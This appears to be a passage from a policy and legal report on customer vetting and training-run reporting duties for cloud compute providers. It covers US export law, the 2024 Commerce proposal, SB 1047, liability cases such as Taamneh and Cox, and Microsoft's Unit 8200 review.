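The Department of Commerce asked for early comments in 2021 and received 21. Some commenters thought any such rule would be ineffective because malicious actors would know how to avoid identity checks. The experiments with shell companies give this objection considerable support. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, which opened in January 2024, would make front companies harder to use. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so a provider could no longer expect the register to reveal who owned a Delaware shell company.

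The objection is strongest for small accounts. A hacker who needs one cheap server for an afternoon can pay with a stolen card, but a customer that wants 20,000 chips for five months needs about $140 million, and the payments leave a trail even if the name on the contract is false. Egan and Heim add that the government could investigate some of these large customers itself, because so few companies want that much compute.

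Most commenters also worried about the cost. The Department estimated that compliance would cost the industry between $270,672 a year for 25 firms and $171.7 million a year for 1,837 firms, or roughly $11,000 to $93,000 per firm. For the upper estimate, it assumed that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud infrastructure, which it considered unlikely. Neither estimate includes the costs to foreign resellers.

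A customer renting 20,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour pays $40,000 an hour, so even $93,000 is less than two and a half hours' rent. But the rule would also have applied to someone renting a virtual server for a few dollars a month. The Department of Commerce allowed an average of 20 minutes of staff time to identify and verify a customer and keep the records, which could cost more than the provider earns from such an account in a year. Twenty minutes is also implausibly short for checking a company whose owners hold their shares through trusts in three countries. The commenters' complaint about cost is therefore fair for a rule covering every foreign account, but weak against a scheme like Egan and Heim's that applies only to customers using frontier-scale compute.

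The Department also proposed letting a provider apply for exemption from the identification rules if it ran an approved programme for detecting and stopping abuse of its services. This would have suited providers that were better at detecting attacks than at verifying customers' identities. Exempt providers would still have had to report large training runs.

Some commenters also expected one sanction to push foreign customers to non-American providers. Under it, the Department could restrict or forbid accounts for a foreign person linked to cyberattacks, or for customers in a foreign country linked to them. Heim and colleagues similarly warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight. The proposed rule left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, which reduced the commercial damage but also created a way around the rule. A foreign customer could have signed up with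 a provider's Irish subsidiary, and the rule would have reached that account only if the subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's services.

### Reporting large training runs

Section 7.308 was the part of the rule that directly concerned AI. The Department of Commerce's draft (2024) would have required a US provider to report when it had "knowledge" that a transaction by or for a foreign person could result in training a large model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks. The report would have been due within 15 days. A foreign reseller would have reported to its US provider, which would have had 30 days from the transaction to pass the report on.

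The report would have identified the customer, estimated the number of operations in the training run, and given the run's start and end dates. It would also have described how the customer protected the finished model's parameters from theft, and any serious thefts or similar incidents in the previous four years. A provider would normally have had to ask the customer for these security details.

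The report did not have to state what the model was for. The rule covered any model that could aid a cyberattack, so a provider might have had to report a French company that was training a general-purpose model for customer service. The Department of Commerce planned to publish technical conditions for deciding which models qualified. Providers would then not have had to guess their customers' intentions, but only if they could measure whether a model met the conditions.

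Order 14110 had set a temporary test. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster, in a single data centre, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Counting 10¹⁵ operations per chip, such a cluster would need:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s

A five-month run on 20,000 H100s would use about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to meet the first part of the test, but it would not meet the second. The cluster would be too slow even at the H100's highest advertised speed, which is about four times the figure used here. The temporary test was therefore aimed at the very largest clusters and would have missed a run that used the same number of operations over a longer time.

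A civil penalty could reach twice the value of the transaction, or about $280 million for the five-month run, which is enough to matter to a large provider. Wilful violations were crimes. But under the draft text, providers would have had 180 days after the Department's decision to act on a restriction against a dangerous customer. (The Department's introduction to the rule gave 30 days.) With a 180-day delay, a restriction announced on the first day of a five-month run would have taken effect after the run had finished.

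In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, the basis for the training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. He left his own Order 13984 in place, which still supported identity checks on foreign customers. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed the Department of Commerce's rule as a proposal when it collected the text in March 2025, almost fourteen months after publication. The Department could in principle finalize the identity checks without the AI reports. It would then know who rented American servers but have no routine way to learn which customers were training large models.

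### California's question about business purpose

SB 1047 was mainly about AI developers. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. One section concerned anyone operating a computing cluster, which the bill defined by a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second.

Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to follow written procedures to:

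- obtain the customer's identity, payment details, contact details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- check the information again if the customer repeatedly used that much compute;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

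Unlike the federal proposal, the bill applied to American customers and expressly required operators to ask about purpose. It did not say what operators should do with the answer, and no stated purpose would have obliged them to refuse service. An answer of "drug discovery" would have been enough to complete the form, and operators did not have to check it by examining the customer's software. Investigators could still have used the answer later by comparing it with what the customer did, because a false statement about purpose is evidence of an intention to deceive.

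The shutdown capability was the more unusual demand. A provider can already cut off a customer that does not pay, so meeting the requirement would probably have been easy for a single site. But the bill did not specify when the operator had to use the capability, and a shutdown would not have affected copies of the model that the customer had already moved elsewhere. The requirement also covered finished models, whereas most of the vetting concerned training.

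Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models could be equally dangerous. He did not address the section on computing clusters, but the bill's threshold for those models also determined when a cluster operator had to vet a customer.

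California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report critical safety incidents, but drops the duty to vet customers of computing clusters. The European Union also chose to regulate developers. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, the draft AI Act had no requirements based on compute. The final version, which *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) dates to June 2024, imposes strict requirements on models that pose "systemic risk", identified by a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. These duties fall on the company that places the model on the market. The Act calls this company the "provider", which readers may confuse with a cloud provider. In the United Kingdom, a 2023 government paper warned against unnecessary burdens on companies deploying AI, though ministers were considering whether to measure compute when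 governing large models.

A law regulating AI developers depends on finding them. Developers are the obvious people to regulate because they know what data they used and which safety tests they ran, but someone training a model in secret would ignore a duty to publish a safety plan. That person might still have to rent chips from a company that kept records.

### Constitutional limits on monitoring

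Lu examines how far the US Constitution would let the government use cloud providers to monitor AI training. She separates the information a provider holds for its own business from the code and data that customers store on its machines. She draws on cases about telephones, email and child sexual abuse material because courts had not ruled on compute monitoring.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not ordinarily restrict a private company, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files for images of child abuse. The law required Google to report such images if it found them, but not to look for them.

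Lu reasons that the Department of Commerce's rule would have passed this test, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about and did not order them to search. This may be slightly too generous, because providers would have had to describe the tools they used to detect such runs, and the Department could have assessed their compliance and recommended changes. A provider without such tools would have felt some pressure to acquire them. Still, detecting a run from chip-hours is much less intrusive than scanning the contents of files.

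Business records have weaker protection than contents. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they reveal those numbers to the telephone company. Lu concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect records of how much compute a customer bought and used. The Court has since given some digital records more protection, including mobile phone location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). An order for 20,000 chips differs from that data because a company places the order deliberately, while a phone records its owner's movements automatically.

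Data encrypted through confidential computing, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell, is a different case. Lu compares using the service to locking a briefcase, and argues that customers who do so can reasonably expect privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr counters that encryption resembles writing in a foreign language, which has never created a right to stop the government from working out the meaning. Lu's analogy is better, because investigators can't guess a modern encryption key the way they can learn a language. The courts had not settled the question, and foreign customers might have less protection than American ones, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not cover searches of a nonresident foreigner's property abroad.

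Automatic monitoring also raises the question of whether the government needs a warrant to open a customer's training data when a provider's classifier has flagged the job as suspicious but no employee has looked at the data. In similar cases involving flagged images, two federal appeals courts found that the government had searched further than the company did, and two found that it had not. A cautious regulator would get a warrant before opening any of the data.

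A customer can also consent to a search, and a provider might seek that consent in its terms of service. Courts disagree about whether accepting such terms is enough. According to Lu, terms are more likely to establish consent if they clearly state that the provider will actively help law enforcement than if they mention it in passing. A customer whose own lawyers negotiated a $140 million contract would struggle to claim that it had not read the terms.

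The First Amendment protects the provider's own speech, including its right not to speak, but the government may require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information if the burden is not undue. Lu thinks names, payment details and a training run's size and time would qualify. A provider's opinion on whether a model could assist criminals might not, because it requires judgment about what the model can do and which uses are malicious. She also argues that forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech, since courts have treated computer code as expression.

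These limits affect some proposals more than others. Egan and Heim's threshold relies on billing records, and the customer supplies the statement of purpose, so neither requires access to the customer's files. The limits matter more for their high-risk reports where these call for judgment, for instance about whether a customer's ties to a foreign country are "strong". SB 1047 would have required similar facts without making operators open any files. The federal training reports would have been least affected if their technical conditions had been numerical. Lu criticises the draft for not explaining who would assess a model's capabilities or how, but a simple limit on the number of operations would have answered most of that criticism.

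Heim and colleagues' verifier role is the hardest to reconcile with her analysis, because a provider would have to open a customer's files to confirm what data it used, unless the customer could prove this through confidential computing. Until such proofs work reliably, the proposals with the strongest legal basis will reveal the least about what a model is for.

### What a training threshold misses

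Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models in 2023 already raised concerns about biochemical weapons despite needing little compute. They would leave these models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to cover them would overwhelm the government with reports about harmless work.

Adapting an existing model is a particularly cheap way to stay under a limit. Take a model of a trillion parameters that anyone can download, and suppose a customer trains it further on a billion fragments of text about breaking into computer systems:

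6 × 10¹² operations per fragment × 10⁹ fragments = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

This further training takes a little over eight hours on 500 H100s at 40% utilisation and costs about $8,000. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for such training, but it was 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 5,000 times as many as this run uses. The customer might not succeed in making a better hacking tool, but a scheme that counted only the compute used in the customer's own run would not flag it.

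A customer may also use the compute only to run a trained model, which is called inference. Running that trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹² operations for each fragment of text it produces. If 700 H100s achieved only a tenth of their peak performance, they could produce 35,000 fragments a second, enough to run 700 tasks at once at 50 fragments a second each. A criminal group could use them to search 700 companies' networks for weaknesses simultaneously. Egan and Heim deliberately left inference out of their scheme, and the federal training reports did not cover it either. The November 2026 export rule does count inference, but 700 H100s fall below its threshold.

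Thresholds also go out of date in two directions. Egan and Heim cited estimates that the compute used for leading models was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would catch more companies each year, including many that were no longer near the frontier. Better algorithms push the other way. At the yearly two-thirds fall in compute needs that Seferis and Fist cite, a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop after three years to:

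2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 27 ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

The customer with 20,000 chips would pass that threshold in little more than a day, and the one with 758 chips in about four weeks. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve could expand the scheme from a handful of developers to a large part of the AI industry. Egan and Heim propose that the government and industry review the threshold regularly. They also allow for raising it if society gets better at coping with powerful models, which would mean accepting that more people could build what was once a frontier model.

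They suggest combining their scheme with the identity checks under Executive Order 13984. Providers would lightly check every account the order covers, and ask detailed questions about ownership and purpose only near the frontier. The foreign customer with 500 chips would then have to give a name and a means of payment, which could help investigators after an attack, but nobody would ask beforehand what it was doing with the chips.

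## When does the law treat a provider as knowing what a customer is doing?

A provider that never asks what a customer is training may still be legally responsible for not knowing. US export law can treat a company as knowing something that nobody there has confirmed. But recent Supreme Court decisions usually protect a general-purpose service from lawsuits by victims, even if it knows that some customers are breaking the law. Laws on illegal online material require a provider to act or report once it is aware of the material, but not to search for it.

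### From actual knowledge to "should have known"

Suppose the customer with 20,000 chips has told its provider that it is building a chatbot for an insurer, but is really training a model to break into power grids.

| Degree of knowledge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The provider is aware of the fact | The customer asks for help with a fault and sends a file describing the model's targets. Support staff read it. |
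| Wilful blindness | The provider believes the fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it | A former employee of the customer offers proof of what the model is for. A manager believes him and orders staff not to open it. |
| Awareness of a high probability | The provider has strong evidence but no confirmation | Staff read the documents, which look genuine, and the customer refuses to explain them. |
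| Should have known | A reasonably careful provider would have found out | The customer has no insurance clients and a stranger pays its bills. Nobody at the provider checks. |

The Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The careless provider in the last row did neither. A standard that requires only awareness of a high probability is easier to prove because the defendant need not have deliberately avoided learning the fact.

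A provider can also know one fact about a run without knowing another. If its billing records show that a customer has 20,000 chips, it could hardly deny knowing that the run is large, but it could honestly say that it doesn't know what the model is for. Whether a law treats the provider as knowing therefore depends largely on which fact the law requires it to know.

### Knowledge in export law

Under US export regulations, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Evidence of that awareness includes consciously disregarding known facts and "willful avoidance of facts". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed amending this definition (Federal Register, 2004), but the same wording is still in use.

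NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement in which BIS relied not just on what an exporter actually knew but on what it had "reason to know", including its awareness that something was very likely true. According to NYU, this standard has been in US foreign bribery law since 1988 and in the export regulations since 1996. In bribery cases, it applies to companies that pay through an agent and prefer not to know what the agent does with the money.

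Agencies differ on how little awareness counts as knowledge. The U.S. Treasury's *§ 850.216* (2024) lists "reason to know" separately from awareness of a high probability. The export regulations treat "reason to know" as another term for knowledge, which they define by the high-probability test. A provider that was merely careless could argue that it falls outside the export definition, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

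Under BIS guidance on the standard, exporters can ordinarily accept what a customer tells them unless they come across a red flag, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. A comparable red flag would be an order for 20,000 chips from an insurer that has never employed an AI engineer. If the exporter's inquiries do not resolve its concerns, it should abandon the sale or submit what it knows to BIS, for example in a licence application.

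The guidance also tells firms not to "self-blind". For example, a company must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect the company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a provider needs a way for support staff to report concerns to someone with authority to act.

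This rule covers information that reaches a firm in the normal course of business, but it does not clearly require the firm to generate more. A provider that switched off its chip-level readings after they raised an alarm would have trouble defending itself, while one that had never collected them would have a better defence. A provider that sells confidential computing to protect customers' secrets would probably also have a better defence, unless it steers a customer it finds suspicious towards the service to avoid learning more.

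In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government has since said it will not enforce, added a red flag for cloud providers. It applies when a provider helps a company headquartered outside a list of favoured countries to train a model whose parameters are subject to export controls. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needs one. Even if enforced, this red flag would not require the provider to ask what the model will do.

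BIS has already applied its knowledge standard to banks that finance exports, which, like compute providers, have a limited view of what their customers are doing. The law firm Davis Polk reads BIS's guidance as placing an affirmative duty on banks to investigate, although BIS accepts that they often have little information about the goods. BIS also recommends that banks screen their customers and, "where appropriate", those customers' own customers against lists of companies that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia since 2023.

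### Liability for a customer's attack

On 1 January 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS). The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it.

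In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that social media companies had aided and abetted ISIS's attack on the Reina nightclub. To aid and abet a wrong, a company must consciously and culpably participate in it and try to help it succeed. The family had shown that the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities, but not that they had knowingly given substantial help to the attack. ISIS had used the same services as everyone else, and the companies had at most "stood back and watched".

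The Court contrasted this with *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and did not know about the killing, but she had kept the accounts for his stolen goods and handled the payments. That made her a willing participant in the burglaries, and violence was a foreseeable result. A court needs less evidence of intent when the help is more direct and unusual.

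A cloud provider's position is somewhere between Twitter's and Hamilton's. Like Twitter, a provider that rents chips on standard terms offers an ordinary service with many lawful uses. But Twitter had hundreds of millions of users, while a provider negotiates individually with a customer that wants 20,000 chips and may assign engineers to keep the job running. If those engineers knew the customer planned to attack power grids and kept solving its technical problems, a court could more easily find that they had joined in.

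The Court also left room for liability where a company provides routine services in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would foreseeably help an attack. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation. Chips are less obviously dangerous than morphine, so an unusually large order would probably not be enough for liability without evidence about what the customer was doing.

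The family could not identify any legal duty for a communications service to cut off customers who use it for crime. The Court observed that when legislatures have wanted a duty to remove content, they have apparently imposed it by statute. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the decision was narrow and that cases with different facts might come out differently.

### Cox and the 163,148 notices

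In the second case, the company had received specific warnings. Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying internet addresses from which someone had shared music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but in that period it disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

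On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no other significant use. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that customers will infringe and fails to stop them. The law professor Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority "seemingly rejected" an older test based on knowledge and material contribution.

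Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too generous to providers. She wrote that the rule would let a provider sell a connection, without risking liability, to someone who said a more scrupulous company had cut him off after years of piracy. The cloud equivalent would be selling compute to a developer who says its last provider closed its account.

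Sotomayor would have kept aiding and abetting as a possible basis for liability. Under that doctrine, courts can sometimes infer intent from near-certain knowledge. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it. Cox would not have been liable under this test because an infringement notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it. The infringer might have been anyone in the house, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox knew even less when it sold access to regional internet companies with thousands of customers of their own.

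That reasoning gives less protection to a provider that rents a whole cluster directly to one company, because the provider knows exactly whose job is running. A provider that rents through a reseller is more like Cox supplying a regional internet company. Renting through a reseller may therefore be the safer commercial choice, but it would also make the customer harder to vet.

### When somebody warns the provider

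Suppose a publisher tells a provider that one of the provider's customers is training a model on pirated books. After *Cox*, the provider could keep serving the customer without becoming liable for contributing to the infringement, unless it had encouraged the piracy or built a service for it. Vicarious liability is a separate claim that requires a direct financial benefit from the infringement, and a lower court had already found that Cox's subscription fees did not qualify.

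A former employee's letter warning about power grids would raise a different issue, because the *Cox* test applies only to copyright. If the model later caused a blackout, the victims would have to show that the provider consciously helped with the attack. The letter would be good evidence of awareness, but under *Taamneh*, doing nothing after reading it would probably not count as participation. Before an attack, there would be no victims to bring a suit, and people cannot claim damages merely because someone trained a dangerous model.

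The same letter could matter much more in export law. If the chips were in Finland and the letter said that the customer secretly belonged to a Chinese company, it would be a red flag, and the provider would have to resolve it or risk being treated as knowing. GW Thompson Law, a law firm's blog, discusses a case in which BIS charged the exporter Unisol after an outsider had tipped it off. The charging document did not address whether anyone at Unisol had read the message, and the law firm questions whether an unread tip should count as knowledge. A provider can avoid that argument by assigning someone to read such messages.

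### Duties that begin with awareness

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal material if it has no actual knowledge of it. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or disable access. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or to search for signs of illegal activity.

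The act only partly covers rented training clusters. Its introductory text gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, so Article 6 should apply to the training data and partly trained models that a customer keeps on the provider's machines. But the act defines hosting as storing information, which does not describe renting out processors well. More fundamentally, Article 6 concerns illegal material and activity. In most cases it is legal to train a model that could help someone attack a power grid, so a warning that the model is dangerous would not give the provider knowledge of anything illegal.

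Article 18 requires a hosting company to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If a support engineer in Helsinki saw files containing plans to attack a hospital's electricity supply, the company would probably have to report them, even though nobody had required the engineer to look.

US law on child sexual abuse material has a similar structure. A provider that obtains actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and can be fined up to $1 million for repeated, deliberate failures to do so. The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor customers or search their files, and it largely protects them from lawsuits over the reports they make. The reporting duty covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public,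 which should include most cloud providers.

Child abuse images suit this kind of duty because possessing them is illegal whatever the owner intends, and software can recognise copies of known images by their digital fingerprints. A new model has no fingerprint on file to match against, and an employee who saw its code might be unable to tell whether it was a weapon or a tool for testing a utility's defences.

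### What cloud contracts forbid

Providers have broader powers under their own contracts. The standard terms that Amazon, Google and Microsoft published in 2025 all prohibit using their services to break the law, violate other people's rights or break into computer systems. Amazon also forbids using its services to threaten or encourage violence, terrorism or other serious harm. Google prohibits activities, such as operating weaponry, in which the use or failure of its service could lead to death or injury. Google and Microsoft require customers to get permission before mining cryptocurrency.

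These terms do not prohibit large training runs or require customers to explain a model's purpose. The companies have more detailed rules for their own AI products, but those generally do not cover customers' own software. The customer training a model to attack power grids would break the ordinary terms by using the model, and arguably by preparing to use it, but the provider would need evidence of the plan.

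Amazon reserves the right to investigate suspected violations and can suspend a customer immediately on notice if, for example, the customer's use poses a security risk to others. Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a violation before suspending it. Microsoft promises reasonable notice unless it believes it must act at once. But all three restrict their own access to customers' data, so a right to investigate does not include a general right to read the training files. Customers as large as OpenAI negotiate their own contracts, which may differ considerably.

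### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance. The unit had stored recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, partly in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft had said in May that reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Some Microsoft employees protested against the company's relationship with the Israeli military.

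Nine days after the report, Microsoft announced a new review by outside lawyers. It said that its standard terms prohibited such surveillance. But it had also committed to protecting customers' privacy, and its president, Brad Smith, later told staff that the reviewers had not accessed the military's content. They could not listen to the recordings or check directly whose calls had been recorded.

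The reviewers instead examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. By 25 September they had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the reporting had helped the review and that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining.

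Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued to supply other services, including cybersecurity. Microsoft relied on its contract and its own principles, without a court order or a finding that the customer had broken the law.

The Microsoft case concerned storage and ready-made AI services, so it is only partial evidence about training runs. It shows that a provider can enforce a rule about purpose without opening a customer's files, if someone else supplies the facts it lacks. Large bills for storage in the Netherlands are consistent with many kinds of work, and they pointed to a particular use only when read alongside the journalists' account. The Guardian had also relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents, so Microsoft already held some of the relevant information.

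The decision came 50 days after the report. In that time, a five-month training run would be about a third complete. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to transfer them to Amazon.

### The reward for not looking

A law that holds providers liable only for what they know gives them a reason to avoid learning what their customers are doing. Early cases about online forums illustrate this. In 1991 a US court found that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the contents. Four years later, another court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of users' posts, partly because Prodigy screened them to keep its forums clean. In 1996 Congress changed the law to protect online services that moderate.

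A rough calculation with assumed figures shows how this might affect a cloud provider. Suppose it would cost $100,000 to investigate the customer with 20,000 chips, the provider expects $28 million in profit from the $140 million contract, and one such customer in a hundred turns out to be one it must drop. The expected cost of looking is:

$100,000 + 1% × $28 million = $380,000

If the law punishes providers only for what they know, a provider faces no penalty for failing to investigate. Suppose instead that a provider could be fined $280 million, twice the value of the contract, for failing to investigate a bad customer. If one customer in a hundred is bad, the expected fine for not investigating a customer is $2.8 million multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover the failure. If an investigation costs about $400,000, it is cheaper than the expected fine once that chance exceeds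 about 14%.

Companies also have reasons other than liability to investigate customers. Microsoft investigated because of its reputation and its staff, and providers look for hackers because hackers harm their other customers. In 2023, under the same law, Google made about 1.47 million reports of suspected child abuse material to the US clearing house, while Apple made 267. Apple had abandoned a plan to scan customers' photos after privacy campaigners objected, so its low figure may have had little to do with fear of liability. A duty that begins only with knowledge evidently leaves a great deal to each company's choice.

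### Questions, presumptions and safe harbours

Under a duty to inquire, failing to ask is itself a violation. BIS's version applies when there is a red flag, which keeps the burden on ordinary customers low but works only if someone notices the flag. A duty triggered by chip count would be harder to avoid, because the provider has to count chips to bill the customer. The customer could still give a false answer that nobody checks.

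Presumed knowledge goes further by making missing answers count against the company, as the 2026 export rule does for chip suppliers. This works reasonably well for establishing ownership, since an honest customer can produce company records, but it would work badly for establishing purpose. An insurer can show that it has clients who want a chatbot, but it cannot prove that nobody will ever use the model to write malicious software. A provider facing this presumption might refuse unfamiliar customers.

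Safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it follows set steps, reward providers for checking on customers instead of punishing them for not knowing what customers do. But they help only if the provider could otherwise be liable. Since 1998, US copyright law has protected internet companies that adopt a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. Cox's lawyer conceded to the U.S. Supreme Court that this protection would do nothing if Cox won, and Justice Sotomayor objected that providers could now abandon their policies without risk. For the same reason, a cloud provider would gain little from a safe harbour against victims' claims that already fail under *Taamneh*.

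Protection against lawsuits by the customer would be more useful. A provider that reported a $140 million client on a mistaken suspicion might be sued for breach of confidence. US law shields banks that report suspicions because they face the same risk. BIS's 2004 proposal would have given exporters a clearer way to protect themselves, through a safe harbour for those that followed set steps. It would also have made them easier to hold responsible, by lowering the threshold for knowledge from a high probability to "more likely than not".

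The Department of Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal would have required providers to report training runs only if they knew of them, though knowledge could include wilful blindness, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains. The proposal also tried to make ignorance less useful to providers by requiring each one to certify every year how it identified foreign customers training large models that could aid cyberattacks. A provider that had chosen not to look would have had to tell the Department so or submit a false certification.

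## Should cloud providers have duties comparable to a custodian's?

Writers on AI policy usually compare cloud providers with banks. Heim and colleagues model their scheme on how financial institutions vet customers, and Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* takes know-your-customer (KYC) checks directly from banking. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison with securities custodians. The bank comparison explains well why a firm should vet its own customers. The custodian comparison adds detailed rules for a firm that delegates work to another firm, as a cloud provider does when it rents out compute through a reseller.

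### Where the comparison holds

Custodians are useful to regulators because a few of them serve many investors. Heim and colleagues point out that each cloud provider likewise tends to serve several AI companies. Providers' machines are also hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier AI requires large clusters of chips, and that these clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

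A market with few providers has drawbacks too. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* notes that investors openly call the cloud market an oligopoly. Vetting duties could strengthen the largest companies at the expense of neoclouds. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their scheme would apply only to customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

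Both industries also have long chains of intermediaries in which the firm nearest the asset may know least about the end client. Custodians deal with this by putting duties into contracts and requiring each client to pass them on. The November 2026 export rule has started something similar for chips by requiring suppliers to ask about a foreign data centre's customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The data centre can answer accurately only if its customers have told it the truth.

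Unlike banks, resellers of computing power may have no supervisor to inspect how they vet customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could enforce security rules on providers through charters or registration, as they do with banks that take insured deposits. If resellers also had to register, a provider could check that someone had at least examined a reseller's procedures.

A custodian doesn't have to know the reason for each trade, but it must know what the account is for. A cloud provider could, without seeing any code, ask a customer whether it planned to train models, what kind, and for whom. If the customer with 20,000 chips said it was building a chatbot for an insurer, the provider would expect a training run, then increasing inference as people began to use the chatbot. A second five-month training run with no sign of users would be a good reason to ask again.

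### Where the comparison breaks down

A custodian's liability to its client is a poor model for protecting the public from misuse of rented compute. A custodian that loses 50,000 shares knows what it owes and to whom. If a customer trains a model on rented chips and someone uses it to black out a city, the victims have no contract with the provider, and nobody could have estimated their losses when the provider signed its contract with the customer. The customer could sue under that contract but may have caused the harm. A custodian's anti-money-laundering duties are a better model, because the state can penalise bad vetting without having to calculate the losses from the resulting crime.

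The provider also has nothing to return. It cannot take back operations the chips have already performed, but it can refuse to supply more. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* makes this ability a central argument for regulating rented compute, which a provider can restrict or shut off at any stage. A provider that stops a five-month run after one month denies the customer 80% of the computation, although the customer may take the partly trained model elsewhere.

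Stopping a run by mistake is expensive. A custodian that wrongly freezes a bond can later release it with the interest. For the customer with 20,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, each day's suspension wastes:

20,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $960,000

A five-day inquiry would cost $4.8 million in idle chips, not counting the delay to the model. A provider is unlikely to halt a run on a suspicion unless the law protects it from the customer's claim for those losses.

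No authority receives reports on training runs the way financial intelligence units receive banks' reports of suspicious activity. A provider that noticed something odd could call the police or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but might struggle to find an official whose job was to assess it. Some people in the US government do have relevant experience. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the export rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. FinCEN and OFAC are also part of the Treasury. A small office could read every report, since it would have only a few hundred large customers to cover.

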